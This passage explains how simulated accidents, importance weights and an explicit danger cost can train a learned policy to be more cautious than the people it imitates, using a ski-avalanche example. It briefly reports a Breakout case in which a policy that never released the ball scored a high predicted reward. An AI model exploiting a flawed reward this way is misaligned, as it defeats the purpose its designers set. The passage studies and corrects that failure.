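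Simulated accidents address the shortage more directly. On a slope with a 1% avalanche risk, 1,000 simulated descents would produce about ten accidents. Engineers could instead trigger an avalanche in half of the descents, which would give the policy 500 accidents to learn from. To keep the averages correct, they would weight each accident by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each safe descent by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The simulator can show what happens in an avalanche, but the 1% figure has to come from another source, such as accident records. If it comes from the skiers' estimates, the policy will learn their misjudgement through the weights.

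Brown and colleagues had some success showing people what a faulty policy does. In Breakout, a policy that never released the ball had a high predicted reward. After they added one recording of it and one of a strong policy to the rankings, the faulty policy's average predicted reward fell from 41.2 to −5.0. With a simulator, people could rank dangerous ski descents in the same way without anyone skiing them.

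With an explicit cost for danger, engineers can also keep the risky demonstrations and still train a policy that is more cautious than the people in them. Waymo's researchers did something similar when they combined imitation with a penalty for collisions. For the slope that 70 of 100 people ski, let q be the policy's probability of skiing and r the value of skiing compared with turning back. Training then maximises

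qr + λ(0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q))

where λ is now the weight of imitation. In the earlier example, the descent was worth −1 without status and with the true risk of 1 in 500. Using r = −1, the policy skis 45% of the time at λ = 1 and 7% of the time at λ = 0.1, whereas pure imitation would ski 70% of the time. But the designers have to set r, and they may misjudge the danger too. If they believe, as the misinformed skier did, that the risk is 1 in 2,000, they will set r to 0.5, and at λ = 1 the policy will ski 78% of the time, more often than the people it learned from.
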